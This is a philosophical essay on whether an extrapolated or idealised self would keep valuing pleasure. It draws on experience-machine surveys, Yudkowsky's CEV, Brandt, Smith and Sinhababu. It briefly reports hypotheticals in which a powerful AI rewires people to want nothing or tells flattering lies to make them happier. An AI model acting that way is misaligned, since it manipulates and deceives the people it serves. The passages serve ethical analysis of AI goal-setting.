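People's choices also depend on what they would have to give up. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less disruptive offers, including a pill that improves how people feel but leaves them in contact with the world. Only 29 percent chose the machine, but 53 percent chose the pill. Someone who takes the pill keeps her actual circumstances but gives up feelings that fit them.

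| Scenario | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's offer | 79 students (Weijers) | 16% |
| Already connected, real life not described | 24 students (De Brigard) | 46% |
| Already connected, real life in prison | 24 students (De Brigard) | 87% |
| Already connected, real life rich in Monaco | 24 students (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | 77 students (Weijers) | 55% |
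| Boris, equally happy in both | 81 online workers (Rowland) | 10% |
| One-person machine, choosing for oneself | 140 online workers (Weijers) | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 online workers (Weijers) | 68% |

These people's answers had no consequences for them, but an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record planned experiments, describes a study with money at stake. Participants decide whether someone called Alex should get an object with original notes, or one with fake notes and some cash. In some cases Alex won't know which he has received. The researchers then compare these choices with the participants' answers to Nozick's question. A participant who turns down $50 on Alex's behalf so that he gets the original notes, even though he will never know the difference, is judging by more than Alex's experiences.

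### Have philosophers thought it through?

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, summarises the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, including whether they would enter the experience machine. Of the 1,642 who responded to that question, 13 percent chose or leaned towards yes, 77 percent chose or leaned towards no, and 10 percent gave some other answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). In PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts*, the editors wonder whether they should have asked if entering would be rational. This matters because a philosopher might stay out for her children's sake while believing that she would be better off inside.

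The survey also asked about three theories of well-being. The most popular was the objective list theory, which holds that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The view that well-being consists in getting what one wants came second, and hedonism came last.

These philosophers' views may not show what an idealised self would value, because they chose to become philosophers. People who find pleasure a shallow aim may be more likely to make a career of philosophy than people who would happily enter the experience machine. A survey of people who stayed in philosophy can't distinguish the effects of reflection from the effects of this selection. To separate the two, researchers would have to question the same people before and after years of reflection, and compare them with similar people who spent those years on something else.

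Philosophers also learn the expected answer. Weijers lists 28 scholars who present the experience machine as a successful refutation of hedonism or similar theories, and many students meet it that way in textbooks. Training doesn't seem to make people much better at following the scenario. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, philosophers were only slightly more consistent than laypeople across different versions of it. Of the philosophers who chose reality, 46 percent ignored part of the scenario or added something to it, compared with 39 percent of the laypeople. One philosopher said they could not ignore "my husband and son", although the question was about the philosopher's own good.

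The philosophers' 13 percent is close to the 16 percent of Weijers's first-year students who would connect to the machine. The questions were worded differently, so the comparison is only weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that decades of reflection tend to change people's minds about the machine.

### A pill for the joy of discovery

We still need to interpret the choices people make in these surveys. Yudkowsky's interpretation starts from a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills would one day replace scientific work by supplying the joy of discovery directly. Yudkowsky said he would make sure never to take one. Stock was surprised, because he thought the pills would be much more fun than the work.

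Yudkowsky accepts that people usually do what makes them happy. He argues that an action can have a welcome result without being done only for that result. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing an essay, he values the relief for its own sake, but he also wants to get on with the essay. To reduce all our values to happiness, we would have to show that happiness is the *only* result we care about, which is much harder than showing that we always care about it, or even that we always care about it most.

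He doesn't think objects or facts have value without anyone to experience them. He sees no value in a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures in a locked room. He thinks a scientific discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it, and the pill supplies only the joy. He would also refuse to live among simulated lovers with no minds, even if another pill could make him forget they were simulated. On this view, happiness is one of many things valuable for their own sake, along with freedom, friendship and art.

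Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, apply a similar thought to the whole universe. They imagine an all-powerful genie that does exactly what we ask, because they are concerned with what goals to give a very powerful AI, which might follow instructions just as literally. If we ask the genie to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. Muehlhauser and Helm expect us to recoil, and they take this as a sign that we value more than pleasure. But it is hard to imagine being one of these minds, and we may instead be reacting to how dull their universe would look to a visitor.

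In a separate essay, Muehlhauser concedes that intuitions about pleasure machines can mislead us, so he turns to neuroscience to argue that people desire more than pleasure. His evidence is that wanting can rise and fall independently of liking. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as other people do. Mice with extra dopamine work harder for sweets but show no more sign of liking them. Rats that are short of salt for the first time want an intensely salty taste that they have never before found pleasant.

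This is a good argument against psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure motivates people, but a much weaker one about what people *value*. One of Muehlhauser's readers gave the example of a smoker who now hates smoking but can't resist it. He wants the cigarette but neither likes it nor thinks it worth having. An idealised self would probably be glad to lose such a craving, as Fred would be glad to lose his hatred of Steve. Research on dopamine can show that we pursue things other than pleasure, but to learn whether we think them worth pursuing, we need cases like Yudkowsky's pill.

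A hedonist can accept almost all of this. She can agree that people want real discoveries and real friends for their own sake and still hold that only the resulting happiness is good for them. People often want what isn't good for them, or avoid what is, such as a trip to the dentist. Few people would want ice cream if it gave them no pleasure, and she suspects that the same is true of many grander things. We would want friends and discoveries even without the enjoyment, but Matthew Silverstein has argued that the desire for pleasure shaped these wants too, so our dislike of the machine also comes from the pursuit of happiness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein's argument requires psychological hedonism to be true, and that the people who turn down the machine look like counterexamples to it.

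Her distinction between what people want and what is good for them seems to avoid that difficulty, and it may well save hedonism as a theory of well-being. But in defending hedonism this way, she admits that most people don't judge as hedonists do. Even if hedonism is true, most people would have to come to accept it during the extrapolation.

### Excitement, calm and suspicion

Most of the people in these surveys were students or online workers in English-speaking countries. An exception is Kelly Inglis's survey at a Chinese university, published in 2021. She described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces constant, heroin-like pleasure without any simulated world, and asked whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3 percent said yes, a strong rejection of the idea that only pleasure matters. But her question was about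 everyone's future rather than one person's good, so we can't compare the figure directly with the others or attribute the difference to culture.

The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes the feelings people have from those they would ideally like to have, which she calls ideal affect. In a 2006 study she ran with Brian Knutson and Helene Fung, European American and Asian American students wanted excitement and enthusiasm more than students in Hong Kong did. The Hong Kong and Asian American students wanted calm more than the European Americans did. Children seem to learn these preferences early. Tsai and other colleagues later found that popular storybooks in Taiwan showed calmer smiles than American storybooks did, and that hearing an exciting or a calm story affected which activities children preferred afterwards.

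All of these groups wanted to feel good, but they disagreed about which good feelings were best. If a storybook can influence that preference, so could the order in which an idealised self was educated. An idealised self that gave up thrills for serenity would still value pleasure, though a European American student might think it had stopped.

Suspicion of happiness is a more serious challenge. In a 2014 review, Mohsen Joshanloo and Weijers found that people in many cultures, including Western ones, are wary of happiness. Some believe that being happy makes misfortune more likely, and some that it makes one a worse person. Some also believe that expressing happiness, or pursuing it, is bad for oneself or for others.

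Most of these beliefs are about what happiness leads to. A woman who won't laugh today because she fears she will cry tomorrow is trying to avoid the tears, so she does care how she feels. If she learned through extrapolation that laughing doesn't lead to crying, her objection would disappear, just as Fred's wish for box A did. The belief that happiness makes people morally worse is harder to remove, because someone who holds it might be right about some kinds of happiness, and might care more about being good than about being happy. Even then, they could think happiness is good, but not good enough to justify becoming a worse person.

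### The standard for comparison

The view that one's own enjoyment is good for oneself seems to be very widely shared today, although the evidence is mostly indirect. People also treat a stranger's enjoyment as good for *him*, as they did with Boris. But they had nothing to lose in choosing for Boris, and they were told to consider only his interests. Their choices don't show that they think his enjoyment makes the world better, or that they would give up any of their own for it.

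The corresponding judgement about pain may be even more secure. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, discusses a rival to hedonism which holds that a person's life goes well when she knowingly realises the goals and relationships she cares about most. Many defenders of this theory still count pain and anxiety as bad in themselves. De Brigard's students, too, were most willing to give up reality when it meant being in prison.

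People disagree about how much enjoyment is worth when it conflicts with something else. Their answers change with the story, especially with who else is in it, so there is no settled trade-off between pleasure and reality for an extrapolation to preserve. Hedonism is a minority view. We can't measure its support by counting those who enter the machine, since some of them may value reality but value the pleasure more. But when Rowland made the two lives equally happy, almost nobody took the hedonist's position that it didn't matter which one Boris chose.

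An idealised self that rejected hedonism would therefore agree with most people today. It would disagree with them only if, all else being equal, it no longer cared whether Boris enjoyed his life.

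## What would each step of an extrapolation do to the value of pleasure?

Whether an idealised self would still care about Boris's enjoyment depends on what the idealisation changes, and people who rely on it have proposed quite different changes.

### Four procedures

Richard Brandt's procedure, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is the plainest. He defined "good" as "rational to desire", and counted a desire as rational if the person would have it after a treatment he called cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that the patient repeatedly and vividly pictures every piece of information that would have a specific effect on his desires. The information comes from the accepted science of his day, other facts supported by public evidence, and logic. Brandt called the treatment "value-free reflection" because nobody tells the patient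 what he ought to want. Someone who pictures his own damaged lungs every morning may lose his craving for cigarettes, but if the craving remains after the full treatment, it is rational by Brandt's definition.

Peter Railton's 1986 theory instead defines a person's good as what a fully informed version of him, who reasons without mistakes, would want the real person to want. Railton's example is a traveller, Lonnie, who is dehydrated without knowing it and craves milk. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real one to drink clear fluids. This difference from Brandt matters for pleasure because an informed version who has lost interest in food can still want the real man to enjoy his dinner.

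Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) also uses an adviser. Smith argues that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, which means having no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and desires that reflection has made as coherent and unified as possible. He also claims that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances, which Brandt's definition doesn't require. If they would want different things, he thinks, there are no reasons of the kind morality presupposes.

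CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at, has the most parts. Its first four clauses describe an improved person, who knows more, thinks faster (which includes thinking better), is more the person he wished he were, and has grown up farther together with everyone else. Under the next two, the AI acts where people's extrapolations converge and their wishes support each other, and leaves options open where they don't. The last two apply the procedure to itself, so that people's wishes determine which of their desires count and whether to rewrite the procedure.

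Yudkowsky also describes three ways a result can be shaky. Spread is unpredictability, such as when you have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and nobody can be more certain than that. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. Wishes cohere when many people share them strongly, with little muddle or spread and little strong opposition. This isn't a majority vote, since a clear, strong preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent.

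We can take Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer Fred through these steps one at a time. Suppose he enjoys feasts and revenge, and cares about his kin's pain but not strangers'. That is a plausible guess about an early human, though there is little evidence for some of it.

### Fred learns some facts

Fred keeps most of his enjoyment of feasts after learning the facts, because roast pig tastes the same to him. He learns which mushrooms made his uncle ill. He also learns that his dead ancestors do not attend, so he loses any enjoyment that came from the honour of their company.

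Brandt's treatment is less predictable. Vividly picturing the pig's death before every meal may put Fred off pork, while vividly picturing the crackling will make him hungrier for it. Both pictures are accurate, so his appetite after the treatment could depend on how long he dwelt on each. The result also depends on whose science he uses. A strict reading of Brandt limits Fred to the science of his own day, which is whatever his elders know, whereas CEV can draw on anything the AI knows.

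Whether Fred would still want revenge depends largely on why he wants it. If he learns that Steve never stole his goat, he has nothing to avenge, and the case is as easy as the diamond in box B. If Steve did steal it, Brandt's treatment has Fred repeatedly picture what a beating would do to Steve. Fred might be sickened if he has a little sympathy for Steve, or he might find the harm the most appealing part if he enjoys revenge.

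The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes a similar objection to Brandt's own use of the treatment. Brandt argued that a person who had been through it would choose to live in a society with a utilitarian moral code. According to the chapter, she would choose this mainly because of benevolence that she has independently of the treatment. Learning about other people's suffering makes a person kinder only if she already cares about others.

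If Fred ignored strangers because he believed they feel less than his sister does, learning that they don't should make him care about them, but not if he already knew and didn't care. Early humans could see strangers wince and hear them scream, so ignorance probably doesn't fully explain why they ignored them. We can't use any of the four procedures to work out in advance which case is true of Fred, because that depends on his starting psychology.

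### Fred makes his desires consistent

Fred now tries to make his attitudes consistent. He says that his sister's pain is bad because of how it feels. That principle implies that the stranger's pain is bad too, and presumably that the stranger's enjoyment is good. But Fred could also be consistent if he decided that he had misdescribed his attitude, and that his sister's pain is bad because she is his sister.

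*Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) lists the choices that remain if there is no objectively correct way to idealise someone. That person has to decide how to resolve each conflict among their preferences and how to weigh their first intuitions against simplicity. They also have to decide which arguments are persuasive, how far from their starting point they are willing to go, and whether to care about consistency at all.

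Smith's stronger requirement, that desires be unified as well as consistent, does not clearly favour concern for strangers. A single principle about everyone's pain looks neater than one with an exception for relatives, but "look after your own" is also a single principle that everyone can follow.

Fred's pleasures raise the same difficulty. If his enjoyment of a feast is good because it feels good, then so is his enjoyment of Steve's beating. Fred can accept this and say that Steve's pain outweighs the pleasure, or he can say that enjoyment counts only when nobody suffers for it. The feasts are still good either way, but on the second answer pleasure is only conditionally good.

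Making his values consistent gives Fred no reason to give up pleasure, but it doesn't prevent him from doing so, since someone who wants nothing is perfectly consistent. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an extreme version of this problem, in which a powerful machine has the goal of satisfying human desires. Because it could not build a world that fits incoherent preferences, it might rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground.

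Some inconsistency may be worth keeping. Heylighen calls the apparent inconsistency of human values "not a bug, but a feature", because values that respond to different situations have helped people cope with unpredictable dangers and opportunities. Fred's generosity at a feast and his suspicion at the border may conflict as principles, but each may still serve him well in its own setting. Replacing both with one rule could lose something he would want back.

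*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives a more encouraging mathematical treatment of refining one's values rather than forcing them into line. It treats a person's present values as revisable hypotheses. Pursuing pleasure directly can prevent someone from getting it, and pursuing a crude version of one's values can likewise prevent one from realising them. The main theorem shows that, under broad conditions, a rational agent can expect to benefit from refining its values if the effort required is reasonable. Another shows that refinement can resolve some dilemmas between values that have no common measure, without having to invent such a measure. Fred might therefore find a way to honour both his feasts and his dead without deciding how much of one is worth how much of the other. But the results assume that reflection takes almost no time or effort, and the paper leaves the question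 of how much reflection is enough to later work. The results also don't imply that Fred would end up with the same values as anyone else.

### Fred becomes the person he wished he were

In Yudkowsky's story, Fred wishes to outgrow his hatred of Steve and hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy. The hope gets stronger over the years, even after he learns that no such beings exist. Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", what we are, from "humane", what we wish we were, and he wants CEV to include that wish. Under CEV, Fred would lose his hatred of Steve and presumably also his enjoyment of revenge.

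But a being of pure energy doesn't eat pork either. If Fred wants only to be free of hatred, he keeps his pleasure in feasting, but if he wants to be free of his body and its hungers, this step removes that pleasure and perhaps the value he puts on it. That loss wouldn't count as drift, since he asked for the change. The story fits both wishes, so extrapolating his values would require finding out which one he has, or whether he has ever distinguished them.

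The order of the steps also matters. In CEV, Fred first chooses which of his desires to include, and the extrapolation then works out what those desires add up to. Suppose Fred is ashamed of his appetite because he thinks the gods punish gluttons. If he chooses before learning that there are no such gods, he leaves his appetite out. Yudkowsky allows a wiser Fred to choose again, and a still wiser Fred after that, but he insists that the process start "from the foothills of your current self". Once Fred has discarded his appetite, his wiser versions may see no reason to bring it back.

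The wish to be better can make the result of an extrapolation more predictable or less so. In Yudkowsky's example, you can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia. If someone doesn't know what kind of person he wants to be, the result is harder to predict, because every later choice depends on who he decides to become.

An adviser can condemn revenge without first making Fred a better person. Smith borrows a case from Gary Watson about a squash player who has just lost badly and wants to smash his racket into his opponent's face. If he were calm, he would walk over and shake hands. But his calm self should advise his angry self to leave at once, because he would hit his opponent if he got near him. Similarly, Fred's adviser can tell him to stay away from Steve. This advice settles what Fred should do, but not whether the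 pleasure of revenge would have been worth anything.

### Fred grows up with other people

Yudkowsky wants an extrapolation in which people influence each other, not one in which Fred makes all his decisions alone in a padded cell. Some of that influence makes people kinder. Company matters most to Fred's indifference to strangers, because a stranger who grows up alongside him can tell him that it hurts, refuse to hunt with him, or become his friend. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that much moral progress came from mistreated groups who spoke up for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. So whose enjoyment Fred comes to value may depend on who grows up with him and can complain. CEV includes everyone alive when it begins. An extrapolation from early humans needs some other rule, and Fred might turn out very differently if he grows up with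 his own band than if he grows up with every human then living.

People who spend time together can also come to agree without gaining any insight. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after the Church's president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Forethought uses this to show how outward conformity can turn into belief. Fred might come to despise feasting in the same way if everyone around him did. Yudkowsky suggests that CEV could ignore some social influences, such as whatever makes trash-talk television appealing, but the people who decide which influences to ignore will already have been influenced themselves.

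Yudkowsky also doesn't assume that growing up together makes everyone kind. Suppose only a fifth of humanity cares about fairness. The others, as indifferent to strangers as Fred, might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule wouldn't hurt the voters themselves. Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility, but he won't write a rule against it into CEV, because then the programmers would be choosing the outcome.

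The more basic the starting psychology is, the more its development depends on other people. A six-month-old baby likes milk and hates pain. But according to Yudkowsky, nothing in the baby's own mind aims at growing up into an ordinary human, and extrapolating its wishes alone might produce a kind of super-infant. It would probably keep seeking pleasure, but there is much less reason to think it would come to believe that pleasure is good, let alone that a stranger's pleasure is good.

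### Why the order matters

A small model shows how the order of the steps can decide the result. It is only an illustration, and no experiment supplied the numbers. Let *w* be the weight Fred gives to strangers' pleasure, from 0 if it counts for nothing to 1 if it counts as much as a relative's. Each round of reflection changes *w* to

*w′* = *w* + *w*(1 − *w*)(*w* − 0.4)

At some point Fred also learns that strangers feel as his kin do, which adds 0.2 to *w* once.

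The last bracket determines the direction of the change. When *w* is above 0.4, reflection reduces Fred's remaining indifference to strangers, because he already cares about them enough that the indifference looks like the exception. Below 0.4, his concern looks like the exception, so reflection reduces it.

Reflection leaves *w* unchanged at three fixed points, 0, 0.4 and 1. Zero and 1 are stable. If *w* is close to 0, each round reduces it by about 40 percent, and if it is close to 1, each round closes about 60 percent of the gap. The fixed point at 0.4 is unstable, because a Fred who is slightly above or below it moves further away with every round.

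Fred's *w* starts at 0.3. If he learns about strangers immediately, *w* rises to 0.5, reaches about 0.70 after five rounds of reflection, and continues towards 1. If he reflects for five rounds first, *w* falls to about 0.165. Learning about strangers then raises it only to about 0.365, which is still below 0.4, and it falls towards 0.

| Rounds of reflection before the lesson | *w* before the lesson | *w* after the lesson | Where *w* ends up |
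|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.500 | Towards 1 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.479 | Towards 1 |
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.455 | Towards 1 |
| 3 | 0.227 | 0.427 | Towards 1 |
| 4 | 0.197 | 0.397 | Towards 0 |
| 5 | 0.165 | 0.365 | Towards 0 |

Fred learns the same fact and reflects by the same rule in every row, but a fourth round of reflection before the lesson reverses the outcome. The order wouldn't matter if the lesson added more than 0.4, because Fred would then end up near 1 whenever he learned it. Nor would it matter if he started at 0.45, because he would get there even without the lesson. The model doesn't cover his own feasts, which he could go on valuing whatever happened to *w*.

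Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard, and he doesn't much mind which one people reach so long as it is a nice place to live. If people's wishes fail to cohere, he would let the AI vary how far it extrapolates and try one other order of evaluation. That wouldn't help here, because if everyone started at 0.3, they would all end up near 1 in one order and near 0 in the other, and their wishes would cohere both times. The AI would accept whichever order it tried first, unless the human "Last Judge" whom Yudkowsky considers appointing rejected the result.

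### Cheesecake and the right to say no

In the cheesecake example, Yudkowsky makes it easier for people's distant selves to forbid things than to require them. Even though he sets the chance that these selves will prize cheesecake at 80 percent, they may protect cheesecakes but not fill everyone's life with them.

Yudkowsky wants distance and spread to weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't do that". This is partly because we have less reason to trust a long extrapolation, since it can go wrong in more places and we can't check it by asking whether the conclusion makes sense to us. It is also because forbidding something usually takes less control than commanding something. If we had no good reason to value cheesecake, we would lose very little by protecting it, but reorganising our lives around it would lose us most of what we might have done instead.

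Suppose that a very distant Fred has stopped valuing pleasure and announces that nobody should feast. Yudkowsky's test is how much of the future a demand rules out, so Fred's doesn't get easier treatment just because it is a prohibition. The narrower the range of futures that people's distant selves want to avoid, the less agreement they need. Protecting cheesecakes rules out very little, but banning enjoyment would rule out almost every future that anyone now hopes for. It would therefore need enormous agreement, far more than a ban on feasts that celebrate revenge.

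The rule limits what an AI may do on behalf of distant selves, but it doesn't settle whether Fred's feasts are still valuable. Yudkowsky became less attached to the rule while he was still writing. He decided that it might make later improvements too hard, and that it belonged more in a description of a nice place to live than in the initial design of CEV.

### Would everyone reach the same answer?

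So far we have considered only Fred, whose extrapolation could have several outcomes. Smith's account needs all fully rational people to agree, and he is somewhat encouraged that moral argument tends to bring people closer together in ordinary life. Yudkowsky doesn't need complete agreement, but he gives reasons to expect a good deal. He argues that many disagreements rest on different guesses about facts, bad solutions to problems, or impulses that people would rather not have. He also argues that hatreds cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up like the light in a laser.

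Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that much moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that today's agreement would last. People with very different values all want health and wealth, because these are useful for almost anything. A hedonist and someone who thinks well-being consists in having one's preferences satisfied can both campaign for better hospitals. Once everyone is healthy and technology can deliver almost any life, the hedonist may want something close to undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, while the other person may think such a life is getting worse.

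They also compare reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but we can infer little from that about where they will be after a hundred miles. On this view, people agree today mainly because nobody has reflected for very long.

Forethought's case is meant to hold whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, Forethought expects most people to find them strange, even alien, so people might learn them and still not want to act on them. If there are none, people have no common target, and each person follows whichever method of reflection they happen to prefer. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, they might disagree about which kinds of brain produce pleasure most efficiently and which experiences are best. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) had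 already described many such "free variables", on which intuitions conflict even among people who agree to judge actions by their consequences.

These are good reasons to doubt that people would agree on the best possible future, which is Moorhouse and MacAskill's question, but weaker reasons to expect anyone to stop valuing pleasure. The two utilitarians disagree about which pleasures are best, but both would be glad that Boris is enjoying himself. Even the person who wants preferences satisfied might count enjoyment as one good among others.

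Some recent work on AI rejects the expectation of agreement. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) criticise the idea that all disagreements come from misunderstanding a deep objective that everyone's better self would endorse, and they cite CEV as an example. They think societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts, even though their members want different things. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call this assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. They think a workable ethics for AI is possible without it, just as a consistent geometry is possible without Euclid's axiom. They add that some disagreements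 do in fact persist however much education, information and time people get.

That evidence comes from real people, who have had far less education and time to think than an idealised self would have, so it can't show what would happen at the end of a long extrapolation. The description also fits Smith better than Yudkowsky, who thinks it quite unlikely that everyone would arrive at one grand theory and designed CEV to fail visibly if humanity's wishes don't cohere. But Leibo and colleagues are right that nobody has shown that more reflection produces agreement, and people who assume it does should argue for it.

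Other authors keep part of the idea. *Against Coercion* (2026) observes that even moral philosophers, moral psychologists, legal scholars and medical ethicists would not currently all agree on any list of values, but denies that this proves there are no real values. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to support human flourishing without imposing one picture of it. They say that the ingredients of a good life vary with culture and circumstances, but they also cite studies in several countries that found shared patterns, such as the importance of close social ties. This is roughly the partial agreement we would expect if people shared some basic goods but disagreed about how to combine them.

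Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want AI to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful whatever an idealised humanity would want. They point out that CEV already presupposes accuracy and competence, since it asks what people would want if they knew more and thought better. But it doesn't guarantee honesty. Flattering illusions about themselves often make people happier, so an idealised humanity might approve of some kind lies. An AI that followed CEV would then tell those lies, which Kazeev and Phan would forbid. Their requirements rule out this way of making people happier but don't settle how much happiness is worth, because they accept that people can legitimately weigh values differently once the requirements are met.

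Of these arguments, the comparison with a random walk is the most worrying for the value of pleasure, because it could apply to any opinion, including Fred's opinion that his own feasts are good. It assumes that nothing keeps an opinion near its starting point, which may be true of some opinions. But Fred can taste the pork whenever he likes, and if the taste gives him a reason to think that enjoying it is good, he will still have that reason however long he reflects.

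## Does the way pleasure feels guarantee that its value survives?

If Fred learns from tasting roast pork that enjoying it is good, an idealised Fred who no longer thought so would have lost knowledge. Extrapolation is supposed to add knowledge, so the extrapolation would have gone wrong. This is the best argument for expecting the value of pleasure to survive any well-conducted extrapolation, but it assumes that people can learn that an experience is good by having it.

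### Looking inward

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu thinks that it can, and that we know hardly anything else about morality. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, starts from four premises that seem to rule out moral knowledge altogether:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is wrong.
2. Moral disagreement is widespread.
3. If error about a topic is widespread, we should keep only those beliefs about it that come from a reliable process.
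4. If error about morality is widespread, no reliable process produces moral beliefs.

Together these imply that a great many moral beliefs are false, that we should keep only the reliably formed ones, and that none are reliably formed. We should therefore give up all our moral beliefs.

Sinhababu cites the end of the *Odyssey* to show how deep moral disagreement goes. Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Yudkowsky expects many disagreements to disappear once people agree on the facts, but Sinhababu suspects that people often choose factual beliefs to suit their moral views. For example, men who think they should have authority over women find it easy to believe that women are less rational.

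Sinhababu avoids the conclusion of his own argument by rejecting its last premise. He holds that phenomenal introspection, attending to an experience to find out what it is like, is reliable. Someone looking at a lemon can tell that her experience of yellow is bright, and he says that someone enjoying herself can likewise tell that her experience is good. When he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something pleasant and is convinced again. In a 2022 essay, *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he compares introspection to Galileo's telescope, which people had reason to trust about Jupiter's moons because it had proved reliable for distant things on earth.

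Some people sincerely believe that certain pleasures are bad. Sinhababu argues that someone who feels guilty about sex, for instance, gets the belief that sexual pleasure is bad from her guilt and not from attending to the pleasure. An idealised self who could tell the two sources apart would presumably discount the guilt.

Sinhababu concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing, but a much weaker claim is enough to show that its value survives. Even if Fred is also right to value courage, pleasure keeps its value as long as he can look inward and see that it is good. Defending this weaker claim therefore doesn't require the sceptical premises, the first of which assumes that moral truths are objective.

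The argument's weak point is its comparison with the telescope. Ships and moons are both visible, so a telescope can show either. Brightness is part of what an experience is like, and if goodness is too, introspection should detect it. But calling an experience good may instead be a judgment that it is worth having. In that case, a long record of correct reports about brightness would be no evidence that the judgment is correct.

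Sinhababu's 2022 essay offers a second argument, which applies to every possible being with moral feelings. He defines good things as those that should please all such beings, and says a feeling is as it should be when it accurately represents its object. Different things please different beings, so pleasure can be accurate for all of them only by resembling what it represents, as a quotation resembles the original words. Pleasure resembles only pleasure in this way, so pleasure is goodness. If this argument worked, an idealised self that stopped valuing pleasure would be misperceiving the world. But anyone who thinks pleasure represents nothing, or different things to different people, can reject the argument.

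### Is goodness a feeling?

Rawlette (2023), in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, says that goodness is part of what pleasure is like. She asks us to imagine a scientist listing every quality found in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette thinks that our ideas of intrinsic value come from these two qualities, and that being intrinsically good just means having the good one.

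G. E. Moore argued against definitions of this kind. He held that "good" can't mean "pleasant", because "Is pleasure good?" seems a real question in a way that "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette replies that the question seems open because "good" has several senses. A pleasure can lead to misery, or show that someone has a cruel character, and so be bad all things considered. She thinks it makes no sense to say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way, and that anyone who seriously said so would have to mean some other feeling. She accepts that even a torturer's enjoyment is intrinsically good, although the disposition behind it is harmful enough to far outweigh that good.

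If Rawlette is right, an idealised self can't deny that pleasure is good without misusing the word "good". But an extrapolation is meant to find out what someone would care about, and a definition can't make anyone care. Rawlette has some evidence that the feeling itself can. The surgeon Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who could no longer feel pain in their hands and feet. The patients ignored the signals that they were injuring themselves. When Brand tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, they switched it off. Pain evidently motivates people in a way that information about damage doesn't. But people can be motivated to do things they don't value, as when a craving motivates a smoker who hates smoking.

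David Pearce goes further in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto on his website HedWeb for using biotechnology to abolish suffering. He treats value as a kind of experience, and has elsewhere described the scale from pain to pleasure as a measure of value built into the world. If he is right, an idealised self that stopped valuing pleasure would be failing to recognise value that was still there.

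Pearce's practical argument rests on psychological hedonism, which he calls a rule of thumb. He reports that he has never caught himself choosing one option when the thought of another was clearly more satisfying. He suggests that even people who die for their country may find the thought of dying for others more satisfying than the thought of living. Yudkowsky's point about the pill applies here too, since a soldier who feels that way may be trying to save her country rather than to feel satisfied. Pearce also calls the brain's dopamine system the final common pathway for pleasure, but on Berridge and Kringelbach's account dopamine produces wanting, not liking.

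### What natural selection explains

Sinhababu, Rawlette and Pearce think that pleasure is good whatever anyone's opinion of it. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about value don't depend on any of our evaluative attitudes. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on those attitudes. People in very different cultures want to survive, think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and return favours. A creature with the opposite tendencies would have run off cliffs and attacked its young. Realists have to explain how this influence relates to the independent truths they believe in.

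If natural selection shaped our values in ways unrelated to the truth about value, it would be an astonishing coincidence for them to have ended up anywhere near that truth. Another possibility is that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive this truth. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, which explains why people value their children, and adding that children really are valuable explains nothing further.

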